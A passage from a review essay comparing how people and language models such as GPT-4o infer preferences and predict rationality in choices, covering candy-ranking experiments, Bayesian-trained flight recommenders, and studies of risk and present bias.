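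Another possibility is that models learned folk theory of mind from text. Novels, reviews and advice columns often explain why people did things. A model trained to predict such writing would learn to explain choices as the writers do, with their habits as well as their good sense. This account predicts that models and people will depart from the inverse model together, as they do in the shock rankings. It is hard to test on a finished commercial model because outsiders do not know exactly what text the model was trained on. Researchers could instead train small models that differ only in how much of this writing is in their training data, and check whether the models trained on more of it agree better with people.

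Liu and colleagues make a different suggestion, that a model may overestimate how sensible people are because editing removes mistakes and faulty reasoning from blog posts, news articles and books. This would explain why a model assumes people act rationally, but not why its inferences stay closer to people's than to the rational criteria. Edited text should bring its inferences closer to the criteria.

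Human raters may also contribute. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Liu and colleagues suggest that such judgments may reflect what raters expect from a model, whereas training on answers that people wrote may bring a model closer to how people behave. A rater who reads an explanation of somebody's choice will probably prefer one that fits the rater's own ideas about people. Researchers could test this by giving the 47 choices to the same model before and after it is trained on raters' judgments. Liu and colleagues tested only finished models, but the test is feasible because Meta has also released versions of Llama 3 that have had no such training.

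Finally, people and models may use the same shortcuts, a possibility that Liu and colleagues leave for later research. Researchers could start by fitting the ten surface features that Jern and colleagues used for the students' rankings, such as how many items the person gave up, to each model's rankings. This would show whether the same features matter to models and to people. Pairs in which two features conflict, such as Rachel's and Lee's choices, would be even more informative, because a model that relied mainly on how much someone gave up would choose Lee, whereas people chose Rachel.

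*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* uses a similar design to study a related question. In it, a model plays a teacher who sees the route a learner took through a network and can reveal one connection to help the learner find a better route. The study fits each model's decisions with the same theories that researchers had used for human teachers. In one theory, the teacher uses inverse planning to work out which connections the learner does not know about. In others, the teacher relies on rules of thumb, such as following the rewards, or doesn't consider the learner's mind at all. The same method, applied to the 47 choices, could show whether a model that agrees with people also reaches its answers in a similar way.

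On present evidence, correct reasoning is enough to explain most of the agreement between people and models about candies, but not their agreement about shocks. The explanation that requires the fewest assumptions is that the question about shocks is ambiguous, and people and models interpret it in the same mixture of ways. Another plausible explanation is that the models learned from human explanations. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

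### Newer models and other tasks

All five models are more than two years old, and a limited search found no repetition of the 47-choice task with models from 2025 or 2026. Repeating it would be worthwhile because the explanations lead to different predictions for shocks. If agreement comes from correct reasoning, stronger models should move towards the rational criteria and could end up further from people. If it comes from human habits in the training text, they should stay close to people.

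*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later comparison. Eight models each recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, who then revealed its favourite. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each of five such rounds, the researchers measured how often the model picked the user's favourite from new sets of three flights. Human participants did the same task for 48 of the 624 simulated users.

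The simulated users always chose according to their preferences, so an assistant that assumed they were rational was correct. A program that used Bayes' rule, starting with every possible user equally likely, was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People went from 39% to 47%, where guessing would give 33%. Llama-3-70B did best among the models, rising from 45% to 58%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. GPT-4.1 Mini only went from 40% to 42%, and the smallest models hardly improved.

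People and the better models thus scored in the same range, well below what the evidence allowed. Similar scores can come from different inferences, since two assistants can each be right half the time and still disagree about most of the flights. Qiu and colleagues compared people and models by accuracy, so their results do not show whether both misjudged the same users in the same way.

Chain-of-thought prompting did not meaningfully improve results here, although it had helped greatly with the candies. One likely reason is that a question about two candy choices contains all the evidence needed to answer it, while the flight assistant has to combine evidence from several rounds and stay open to several explanations as it does so. Running 30 rounds instead of five did not help much either. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training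 often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on examples of the Bayesian program making guesses, including its wrong ones in the early rounds. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had been stuck at 37% before this training. Afterwards it reached 76% after five rounds, far above the human participants. Training on examples in which the assistant always knew the right answer helped less, bringing it to 61%. How closely a model's inferences resemble people's therefore depends partly on what its developers train it to imitate, and more training can bring its accuracy closer to people's or raise it above theirs.

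Results also depend on the prompt. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), models and human participants had to infer what a partner wanted and then act on it, for instance by fetching the right key. GPT-4o chose the best action about 7% more often than people did with one prompt, but did far worse than people with another, often choosing actions that were possible but wasteful. A single score for "the model" would hide this difference, as well as the gap between 0.65 and 0.97 for candies.

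Other evidence suggests that written reasoning still matters for newer models. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* tested people and a broad set of contemporary models on a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather. The task does not involve anyone's preferences, so these findings support the result for the 47 choices only indirectly.

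Some researchers now build the inverse model themselves and use a language model to supply its parts. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes 20 hypotheses about what a person called Alice prefers. At each step, it lists six things she might do and estimates how likely each would be under every hypothesis. The system then updates the hypotheses based on what she does. This system inferred preferences better than the same kind of language model did with zero-shot prompting.

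Jern's students could see every option on the card in the candy experiment, but in daily life an observer has to imagine what else the person could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to propose these alternatives and estimate how desirable, risky and tiring each would be. A separate cognitive model then draws the inference. When such a system's inferences match people's, this is partly evidence for the forward model its designers chose, and much weaker evidence of what a language model would assume about people without a forward model.

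## Why agreement on a ranking does not measure how rational people are assumed to be

GPT-4o and the students put the 47 choices in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But the task does not measure how reliably they expect people to choose what they like, or how reliably people actually do so. We would need to know both to conclude that either GPT-4o or the students over-assume rationality.

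Agreement on a ranking cannot measure how people choose, because Jern and colleagues invented both the choices and the people making them. The person who gives up four candies for X in Choice 47 has no tastes beyond what the card shows. If a student decides that this person loves X, no fact about the person could show that the student read too much into the choice. The task also provides very little evidence of what the students expected, because they only had to put the cards in order.

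### The same order at every level of noise

The earlier calculation for Choice 34 (X over A) and Choice 38 (X over A and B) set the rationality parameter b to 1, but an observer could assume any other positive value. Each candy is still worth 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4.

For Choice 34, only two cases make X worth 2. Both candies are worth 2 with probability 0.16, and the person then takes X half the time. X is worth 2 and A is worth 1 with probability 0.24, and the person then takes X with probability 1/(1 + exp(−b)). The overall probability of taking X is one half, since nothing distinguishes the candies beforehand. Bayes' rule therefore gives

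P(X is worth 2 | Choice 34) = 0.16 + 0.48 / (1 + exp(−b))

which rises with b. The same method for Choice 38 has more cases but works in the same way. The last row of the table is for an observer who expects people always to take the best candy and to pick at random if candies tie for best:

| Rationality parameter b | Chance of taking a candy worth 2 over one worth 1 | Mean utility of X after Choice 34 | Mean utility of X after Choice 38 |
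|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.51 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| Infinite | 100% | 1.64 | 1.78 |

Before either choice, the mean was 1.40. The observer in the first row thinks people choose almost at random and hardly changes that estimate. The observer in the third row changes it roughly ten times as much. Yet all four observers rank these two cards in the same order as the students did, with Choice 38 above Choice 34.

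The same is broadly true of all 47 choices. To check how much their results depended on the distribution of utilities, Jern and colleagues kept the mean at 4 and varied the standard deviation, originally 2, from 0.25 to 16, then separately varied the mean. These changes had little effect on how well the models fit the students' rankings.

Although they did not present this as a test of b, it comes close to one because spreading the utilities further apart makes people choose more reliably, as a higher b would. With the original settings, an observer expects people choosing between two candies to take the one they like less about one time in six. The figure is around 40% with the smallest spread and below 10% with the largest. Observers with any of these expectations would rank the cards much as the students did.

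### Different choice rules, similar rankings

Changing the rule itself also made little difference for candies. Jern and colleagues compared three rules, using absolute utility (how much the person likes X) to rank the choices. The first was the usual noisy-rational rule, which economists call the logit model. The second, the probit model, assumes that the hidden influences on a choice follow a normal distribution. The third sets the probability of choosing an option to its share of the total utility. If Alice's three lunches are worth 3, 2 and 1, she takes them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time under this linear rule, and 67%, 24% and 9% of the time under the logit rule with b set to 1.

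| Choice rule | Rank correlation with students, candies | Rank correlation with students, shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probit | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Linear | 0.96 | 0.71 |

They concluded that the approach succeeds because it inverts some sensible model of choice, and that the details of the model matter much less. The candy rankings are therefore useful for testing whether people reason backwards from choices to preferences, but they can hardly help identify which model of choice people have in mind.

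A ranking can still count against a rule if the rule changes the order, as the linear rule's poor result for shocks shows. A share of negative utility makes no sense as a probability, so for shocks Jern and colleagues used one minus the option's share of the total unpleasantness. Suppose each shock has utility −1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Under the adapted rule, the mean utility of X is −1.32 after someone takes X over A, but −1.34 after they take it over both A and B. An observer using this rule would treat the choice with more alternatives as weaker evidence that the person tolerates X. The students ranked these two cards the other way round, with average ranks of 29.9 and 38.0. The reversal comes from the shape of the adapted rule, so the low correlation does not show that people expect others to choose more reliably than the rule allows.

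Jern and colleagues also considered a maximising model, in which people always take the option whose visible contents they like best. Its predictions for Experiments 1 and 2 closely matched those of the noisy-rational model, so neither experiment could show whether observers allow for any noise in other people's choices. They designed a third experiment to find out.

### Experiment 3: does a repeated choice count as more evidence?

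Suppose Rachel takes candy X over candy A twice. If she always takes what she likes best, the first choice shows that she prefers X to A, so an observer learns nothing from the second. If her choices are noisy, she might have taken X the first time by chance, and the second choice makes this less likely. With the values used above and b at 1, the mean utility of X rises to 1.51 after one such choice, 1.61 after two and 1.70 after three.

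Jern and colleagues recruited 30 people online and showed each of them eight pairs of choices in random order. For each pair, participants judged which of two people liked X more. Two of the pairs differed only in how many times someone had made the same choice. Other pairs varied features such as the number of options or candies the person turned down, and some choices included duplicate bags, such as when someone took X over two bags that each contained A. Under the maximising model, the two choices in every pair are equally strong evidence that the person likes X, whereas under the noisy-rational model one is always stronger.

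Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, so, unlike in Experiment 2, they could choose the midpoint if they thought the evidence was equal. In all eight pairs, the average rating favoured the choice that the noisy-rational model predicted (one-tailed tests, p < .001 for seven pairs and p = .033 for the eighth). Jern and colleagues concluded that people "do not necessarily expect others to maximize utility".

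That conclusion is narrower than it may seem, for two reasons. The first is that the maximising model draws utilities from a continuous range, so two candies are never exactly equal. Participants, however, may well have thought that Rachel liked both candies equally and picked one at random. In that case, a repeated choice is informative even if she never takes a candy she likes less. For the maximiser in the last row of the table, who picks at random between equally good candies, taking X over A a second time raises the mean utility of X from 1.64 to 1.76.

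The other reason is that people may have motives that an observer cannot see. In the maximising model, only the candies on the card matter. Someone who also weighs calories and variety, even perfectly, will seem erratic to an observer who sees only the candies. Participants who treated a repeated choice as further evidence may have been allowing for hidden motives rather than mistakes.

Rules of thumb could produce some of the same judgments. Observers who think that turning down more bags shows a stronger preference would see choosing X over two bags of A as stronger evidence than choosing it over one, without any view about noise. The noisy-rational model also counts the duplicate bag as extra evidence, which raises its mean for X from 1.51 to 1.55 when b is 1. But the same behaviour causes the model's error with red and blue buses, so agreement between people and the model on such pairs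 is not obviously a sign of good reasoning. Agreement on repeated choices is more persuasive, because seeing the same choice twice is evidence that it was not an accident.

Experiment 3 rules out the strictest assumption, that people always take the visible option they like best and are never indifferent. But it does not give a value for b, because a rating of 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale has no known equivalent in utility, and every positive, finite b predicts the same direction in every pair.

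### Two readings of the same article

Liu and colleagues describe these findings very differently, writing that the 47-choice rankings show that humans ascribe "almost perfectly rational decision-making models" to the people they observe. They also cite the article as evidence that people expect others to be more rational than those others really are. They do not mention Experiment 3.

Part of the disagreement is about whether "rational" describes the observer or the chooser. Liu and colleagues call absolute and relative utility "rational models", and the students' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with both for candies. This correlation shows that the students drew sensible conclusions from the choices they saw. But an observer can also reason perfectly about a person who chooses almost at random, as the observer with b at 0.2 in the table does. The correlation is therefore mainly evidence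 of how well the students reasoned, rather than of how rational they thought the chooser was.

*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites the article for a narrower idea, that people infer preferences by Bayesian inference over models of choice, and describes it as validating that idea with adults and in more complex settings. This idea does not depend on how noisy people expect choices to be.

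The same logit equation can also describe either a perfectly rational person with private reasons or a somewhat unreliable person with none. In the rule's standard interpretation, each option's utility has a part the observer can see and a part the observer can't, and the person always takes the option with the highest total. Choices look noisy because the observer doesn't know the hidden part. *The Child as Econometrician*, which Liu and colleagues also cite, describes its model as resting on the assumption that, in the learner's mind, people pick the options with the greatest subjective utility. Jern and colleagues call that model essentially identical to their own. Whether a logit model counts as "almost perfectly rational" depends on which description the observer has in mind, and we can't determine that from the rankings.

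The two readings agree on the weakest of the three senses of rationality distinguished earlier, that people's choices serve their aims. The students' rankings would make little sense if the students thought people's choices had nothing to do with what they liked, and the same is true of GPT-4o's rankings.

The two readings can both be true about random noise, because "almost perfectly rational" still allows occasional mistakes. Participants who expected people to take the better candy 99% of the time would also have treated a repeated choice as further evidence. But the article gives no reason to prefer that figure to 73%. If anything, in the model that Jern and colleagues used throughout, a person choosing between two candies takes the wrong one fairly often.

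These experiments do not show whether participants expect other people to have systematic biases. The cards involved no delays, odds or immediate temptations, so they gave no occasion for the biases that psychologists have documented. Participants would probably have given the same answers whether or not they expected people to have such biases.

To test the further claim that people expect others to be *more* rational than they really are, researchers also need to measure how people behave. Jern and colleagues did not study any real choosers, so their article cannot confirm or refute this claim. The evidence has to come from scoring predictions against real choices.

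This also applies to language models. Liu and colleagues treat the models' high correlations with the two utility criteria as evidence that they "implicitly assume rationality in this setting". The correlations support this only in the weakest sense of assuming rationality. They don't show how much noise the models expect in people's choices. GPT-4o could expect people to be far more or far less reliable than the students did and still have produced nearly the same ranking. The models compared two cards at a time, but this provides no more information about the noise they expect, because each comparison shows only which card they judged stronger.

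### What a test of the stronger claim needs

A better test would use real people whose preferences researchers had measured separately from their choices. For example, people could first rate a set of candies and later choose between pairs of them, such as X and A. Observers would see only the choices and estimate the probability that each person had rated X higher. Suppose 80% of the people who chose X over A had rated X higher, but observers put the probability at 95%. The observers would have overestimated how rational people were, at least with respect to noise in their choices. If they said 65%, they would have underestimated it. A ranking of the choices could not distinguish these results.

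Researchers need answers in units they can compare with behaviour, such as probabilities or frequencies (for example, how many out of 100 people who prefer X would take it). Estimates of how much someone likes X are harder to use, because researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether someone strongly prefers X or reliably chooses what they prefer.

Response times might help to separate the strength of a preference from how reliably people are assumed to act on it. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, point out that a choice shows the direction of a preference but little about its strength. Faster decisions tend to indicate stronger preferences, and they found that observers can use this. A person who takes X at once and another who hesitates before taking X look the same on one of Jern and colleagues' cards. Adding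 response times would give observers some evidence of strength that does not depend on how reliable they think people are.

A ranking task could still measure expected noise if researchers selected choices whose order depends on it. For example, they could compare someone who takes X over A twice with someone who takes X over A and B once. With the values in the table above, the repeated choice gives X a mean utility of 1.45 when b is 0.2, 1.61 when b is 1 and 1.75 when b is 5, while the single choice gives 1.43, 1.56 and 1.78. An observer should therefore rank the repeated choice higher if they expect a lot of noise and lower if they expect very little. The order changes when b is about 3. That number would be different for candies with other values, so researchers would again need to know the scale of people's preferences.

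Researchers need a separate test of whether observers expect bias, using choosers who depart from their preferences in a known direction. They could show observers only what a person like Alice buys at the counter, then compare the observers' inferences with what she orders a day ahead. Observers who expect temptation to affect her choice should be less likely to conclude that she prefers cake. A test with only random errors would not detect this difference, because an observer can anticipate random errors accurately without expecting any bias.

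Liu and colleagues gave language models the 47 choices from Experiment 1 but not the eight pairs from Experiment 3, and a limited search found no study that has given models those pairs. They would be easy to add, although the prompts would need changing. Experiment 3 tests whether an observer considers two choices equal, but Liu and colleagues discouraged ties throughout, and their zero-shot prompt accepted only "Choice 1" or "Choice 2" as an answer.

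A model that did rank them equally might simply be failing to use the additional evidence, as language models often have in related tasks, rather than assuming perfect rationality. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* reports that the performance of Google's Gemma 2 models on the flight-recommendation task stayed constant as they saw more of a user's choices. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), a language model's recommendations were about as far from the best option after 125 past choices as after five, for most of the preferences the researchers tried. An assumption of perfect rationality cannot explain these failures, because new choices from new options are informative even about someone who never makes a mistake. A language-model version of Experiment 3 should therefore include pairs where the extra choice is informative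 however rational people are assumed to be, such as X over A followed by X over B. Only a model that used the extra choice in those pairs and ignored exact repetitions would be behaving as if it assumed that people are perfect maximisers.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) returns to the flight task of Qiu and colleagues and compares language models with a Bayesian assistant at three levels: the flight a model recommends, the probability it gives to each flight, and its beliefs about the user's preferences. A model's beliefs can't be observed directly, so the study estimates them with linear probes, simple statistical models trained to read information from a language model's internal activity. Two models can recommend the same flight while holding different beliefs about the user, just as two observers can rank the candy choices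 identically with different values of b.

The third level includes the likelihood, which is the probability that a user with given preferences would make a particular choice. Any assumption about the user's rationality belongs in the likelihood. But Qiu and colleagues' simulated users never chose badly. To find out whether a model assumes too much rationality, researchers would have to add users who sometimes choose badly and record how often they do.

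## Predictions by people and by models, checked against real choices

Gambles are well suited to checking predictions against real choices because each gamble has an expected value, found by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. For example, a 1% chance of winning $200 has an expected value of $2.

A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value and would be indifferent between that gamble and $2 in cash. A risk-averse person would take the cash, and a risk-seeking person would take the gamble. Economists accept some departures from risk neutrality as reasonable, since someone may sensibly value a first $10,000 more than a second. But that reason barely applies to small sums, and it can't easily explain why the same person avoids some risks and seeks others. *Improving one's choices by putting oneself in others' shoes* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2017) therefore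 treats risk neutrality as the rational standard for moderate amounts, and Liu and colleagues use the same standard for language models.

### How people expect others to gamble

People depart from risk neutrality in a fourfold pattern. They tend to prefer a 1% chance of winning $200 to a sure $2, but prefer a sure $198 to a 99% chance of winning $200. Losses reverse both preferences. Most people would rather pay $2 than face a 1% chance of losing $200, but would rather face a 99% chance of losing $200 than pay $198.

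*Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* (Faro and Rottenstreich, 2006) reports four studies in which people expected others to show a weaker version of this pattern than they actually did. In one task, participants considered a lottery with either a 0.1% or a 99% chance of winning $4,000. They either named the amount of cash they would find as attractive as the lottery or predicted the amount others would name. The predictions were more risk neutral than the real answers, meaning they were closer to the lotteries' expected values of $4 and $3,960. Participants who rated themselves as more empathetic made more accurate predictions.

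In *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, Hsee and Weber (1997) had earlier described what looked like a different mistake, that people expect others to take more risks than they would themselves. In their first study, 99 University of Chicago students chose between a sure amount, from $400 to $1,600, and a coin flip for $2,000 or nothing. They answered similar questions about paying fines and about sums one-twentieth the size. They also predicted the choices of someone like most American college students. The researchers scored each set of answers from 1 (always taking the sure amount) to 8 (always flipping the coin), with 4.5 for risk neutrality. The students' own choices scored well below 4.5, and their predictions for others scored much closer to it.

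Since these students were risk averse for both gains and losses, expecting others to be more risk neutral meant expecting them to take more risks. Faro and Rottenstreich separated these two predictions by including gambles where people seek risk. For those gambles, participants underestimated how much risk others would take.

Hsee and Weber's second study took place in a college dining hall. The 159 participants made choices for themselves and then predicted those of other students in the United States, other students on campus, or whoever was sitting closest. They expected both groups of students to take more risks than they did themselves, but not the person nearby. In the third study, 141 Ohio State students could win $50 for perfect predictions, and different students made the choices and the predictions. Participants still overestimated how much risk "an average student on this campus"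 would take, but not how much the person in the next seat would.

Hsee and Weber explain this by the role of feelings in risky choices. People avoid a gamble partly because they dread losing, but they find it hard to imagine that an abstract stranger feels the same dread. They therefore base a prediction partly on their own attitude and partly on risk neutrality:

predicted score = w × own score + (1 − w) × risk-neutral score

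The weight w is larger when the other person is easier to picture. Someone who scores 3 will predict 3.75 for a stranger if w is 0.5, and 3 for a neighbour if w is 1. Predicting 3 for the neighbour means assuming that the neighbour is like the predictor. That prediction will be right on average if both come from the same population, but it can be badly wrong about a particular neighbour.

A later experiment covered the whole fourfold pattern. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?*, had 69 students make 90 choices between a gamble and a sure amount with the same expected value, while another 69 predicted those choices. A risk-neutral person would have no reason to prefer either option and so would take the gamble about half the time. In all four parts of the pattern, the predicted rate of gambling was closer to half than the actual rate. Predictors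 also underestimated how elated or disappointed the choosers expected to feel, which supports the explanation based on feelings.

But the predictions may have been closer to half because the predictors were unsure, rather than because they assumed others were more rational than they are. Someone who guessed at random would pick the gamble half the time and so appear to expect risk neutrality. Similarly, an unsure participant in Hsee and Weber's studies might have switched options near the middle of the list, which was also the risk-neutral point.

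Two of the earlier results count against this explanation. Faro and Rottenstreich found the same error with prices, even though an unsure participant has no particular reason to settle near $4 for a lottery that could pay $4,000. Hsee and Weber's participants knew little about the person sitting next to them, so uncertainty should have affected those predictions too.

Li and colleagues provide the strongest contrary evidence. They asked 115 students in Rotterdam two questions. In the first, students started with €20 and chose between a sure gain of €5 and a 25% chance of gaining €20. In the second, they started with €40 and chose between a sure loss of €15 and a 75% chance of losing €20. The final amounts were the same in both questions. Students also predicted another participant's answers, and one person in each session played a randomly chosen question for real money, with €15 for a correct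 prediction.

For gains, 63% of choices and 62% of predictions were safe. For losses, 75% of choices and 78% of predictions were risky. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Li and colleagues did not find the error.

This close match does not show that the students predicted well. If every student had known that 63% of others would take the sure €5, 100% of them should have predicted that choice, because it gave the best chance of winning €15. Li and colleagues call the match a paradox. The students may have predicted what they would choose themselves, since each student's choices and predictions were clearly correlated. The study also could not measure how strongly students expected others to seek or avoid risk, because it asked only two yes-or-no questions.

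### Expecting others to put things off

People do expect others to show at least one systematic bias. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, studied present bias, the pull towards immediate rewards and away from immediate effort. She began with 57 students on an accounting course at the University of San Francisco, who had until 2 April to email their instructor the name of a company they would analyse. On the first day of the course, they predicted when they or their classmates would send the email. The average prediction was 22 days before the deadline for themselves and nine days before it for their classmates. The actual average was seven days. The error about classmates was too small to distinguish from chance.

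Late emails can have causes other than present bias, such as a busy term, so Fedyk followed the survey with a laboratory experiment that measured the bias more directly. Participants did a dull task, pressing a key whenever an asterisk appeared. Over four weekly sessions, they chose how many extra one-minute rounds to do for pay, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later date. The 198 people who finished the experiment chose about 3.3 fewer rounds when they had to do the work immediately.

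Participants expected to choose virtually the same number of rounds on the day as in advance, but they expected others to choose about 1.4 fewer. Fedyk calculated this drop from participants' predictions of what others would choose in advance and on the day, so it doesn't just reflect a belief that other people are lazy.

The published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté* expresses these results as a parameter, β. In the usual model of present bias, a person multiplies the value of every later outcome by β, so a β of 1 means no present bias and a lower β means more. Participants' choices implied a β of 0.82. They believed others had a β of 0.87 and they themselves had a β of 1.03, so they expected most of other people's bias and none of their own.

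Some features of the experiment may have made the predictions about others unusually accurate. Participants tried the task before predicting anything and saw how people in a pilot study had felt about it. Another 166 people agreed to take part but did not finish.

Fedyk connects her results with the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice biases in others more readily than in oneself, which Pronin, Lin and Ross described in 2002. This tendency counts against the idea that people assume everyone is rational. But people can think others are more biased than themselves and still underestimate how biased others are, as participants in Fedyk's laboratory did.

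Dividing the departure that people expected by the real departure makes these results easier to compare. For gambles, the departure is the distance from 50%:

| Study and measure | Real choices | Predictions for others | Share of the departure expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, gambles taken, small chance of a gain | 58% | 47% | None |
| Sun and colleagues, gambles taken, large chance of a gain | 31% | 39% | 58% |
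| Sun and colleagues, gambles taken, small chance of a loss | 23% | 32% | 67% |
| Sun and colleagues, gambles taken, large chance of a loss | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues, safe choices for gains | 63% | 62% | 93% |
| Li and colleagues, risky choices for losses | 75% | 78% | 114% |
| Fedyk, drop in rounds when work is immediate | 3.3 | 1.4 | 42% |
| Fedyk, β (1 means no bias) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 72% |

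People therefore expect strangers to gamble more rationally than strangers actually do, at least when they picture them only as a group. They usually expect the right kind of departure from rationality but underestimate its size. In the laboratory, they also clearly expect other people to be present-biased, but underestimate how much. Their classroom predictions of others' present bias were about right. The error is largest when people predict their own self-control. These results all concern systematic bias, so they don't show whether people expect too little random noise in others' choices.

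### Language models and 9,831 gambles

Liu and colleagues asked the five models from the 47-choice test to predict which gamble a person would choose in problems from choices13k, a large dataset of human choices between pairs of gambles. They used the 9,831 problems in which participants had seen the probabilities and received feedback. At least 15 people had answered each problem five times.

The table shows the rank correlations of the models' predictions with which gamble had the higher expected value and with the proportion of people who chose each gamble. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with which gamble had the higher expected value.

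| Model | Expected value, chain-of-thought | People, chain-of-thought | Expected value, zero-shot | People, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The correlations of 0.94 and 0.48 are easier to compare as percentages. If two lists of yes-or-no answers are each half yes and half no, their correlation is 1 − 2d, where d is the share of items on which they disagree. Liu and colleagues published errors of 0.028 for GPT-4o and 0.258 for people, which fit this formula almost exactly as values of d. This suggests that they reduced the human data to the majority's choice before comparing it with expected value. If so, the majority chose the gamble with the higher expected value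 in about 74% of problems, while GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting predicted that choice in about 97%.

With zero-shot prompting, GPT-4o predicted the option with the higher expected value in about 64% of problems, less often than the majority of people chose it. All the zero-shot correlations with expected value were lower than people's 0.48. Liu and colleagues' claim that models expect too much rationality therefore depends on the models writing out their reasoning first.

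Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of human choice to GPT-4-Turbo's zero-shot predictions. A model based on expected value fitted much worse than one in which each extra dollar matters less than the last, so the predictions seem to reflect some ordinary risk aversion. People also distort probabilities when they choose, but adding this to the model hardly improved the fit. The best-fitting model combined a rule that used probabilities accurately with one that ignored them.

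### Do the prompt and the scoring explain the result?

The prompt describes someone who chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Given this wording, a model may calculate the expected values and predict the option with the higher one. Its answer is then a prediction about a person with this goal, and it might predict something else for people in general. When Liu and colleagues changed the person's age and gender, the correlation between GPT-4o's chain-of-thought predictions and expected value stayed at 0.96 or 0.97, but they do not report removing the goal from the prompt.

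Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Behavioral Economics of AI* on how much such a phrase matters. They told language models to think of themselves as rational investors before answering questions from psychology experiments. This made the models' answers only modestly more rational. The stated goal could have had a similar effect on predictions about other people, but the tasks are different enough to make this inference uncertain.

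The payment rule causes a different problem. Under the rule given in the prompt, the person receives 10% of the result as a bonus, or nothing if the result is negative. Suppose Machine A pays $5 for sure, and Machine B has an even chance of paying $16 or losing $10. A has the higher expected value, $5 against $3. But A gives a bonus of $0.50, while B gives an average bonus of $0.80 because its loss costs the person nothing. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would choose B, which would be irrational by Liu and colleagues' standard. Some of the human choices that went against expected value may therefore have been sensible.

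The scoring also makes the predictions look less accurate than they were. With chain-of-thought prompting, each model gave one answer per problem, and Liu and colleagues compared that answer with the proportion of people who chose each gamble. If 60% of people choose A, the best single answer is A, but it differs from the human proportion by 40 percentage points. If the human proportions followed a bell curve centred on 50%, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would have a correlation with them of only about 0.80. A figure like 0.80 is therefore a fairer benchmark than 1 for GPT-4o's correlation of 0.61.

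Llama-3-70B's results depended on the format. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its correlation with people from 0.53 to 0.62, but also raised its mean squared error from 0.114 to 0.163. Its zero-shot predictions combined at least 15 answers per problem, so they could express a 60–40 split, which a single answer cannot.

The all-or-nothing answer format does not explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed expected value so closely. A perfect predictor of the majority would also give all-or-nothing answers, and its correlation with expected value would be 0.48, the same as people's. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble. Its mean squared error with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 0.164 to 0.128, but its correlation with expected value was still 0.85.

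One published figure appears to contradict the main result. A robustness check used different temperatures, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. At the lowest temperature, it reports a correlation of 0.54 between GPT-4o's chain-of-thought answers and expected value, where the main results give 0.94. The 0.54 is probably a copying error, because the first two values in that column are identical to those for agreement with people. The tests with different ages and genders also support the higher figure.

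### Better predictions from imagining a monkey

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for a monkey. With chain-of-thought prompting, these predictions correlated less with expected value than its predictions for a man or a woman did (about 0.87 versus 0.97), but more with real people's choices (about 0.63 versus 0.54).

Random mistakes alone should have made GPT-4o's predictions agree less with people's choices, so some of the mistakes it predicted for a monkey must be ones that people make too. The model evidently contained some useful information about how choices depart from expected value but did not use it when the prompt described a person. The monkey prompt did not help with zero-shot prompting, where the correlation with people's choices was 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 to 0.53 for the human descriptions.

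### The missing human predictions

Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices in these gambles, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their gamble experiment can show that GPT-4o overestimated how rational the choices would be, but not that people would have overestimated it as much. Liu and colleagues cite Faro and Rottenstreich as evidence that people err in the same direction.

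Judging by the available numbers, GPT-4o's error may have been larger than that of Sun and colleagues' participants. The majority chose the option with the lower expected value in about 26% of problems, and GPT-4o predicted this in about 3%, roughly a tenth as often. Sun and colleagues' participants expected at least half of the real departure from risk neutrality in three of the four parts of the fourfold pattern. The comparison is rough because one figure counts problems and the other measures how strongly people seek or avoid risk. Sun and colleagues also used different gambles, in which the two options always had equal expected values.

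A direct comparison would require people and models to predict choices between the same gambles from the same instructions, preferably as percentages. People might predict a majority close to the real 74%, or one closer to GPT-4o's 97%. Only the second result would show that GPT-4o resembles people in its predictions about gambles as well as in its inferences from choices.

### Guessing games

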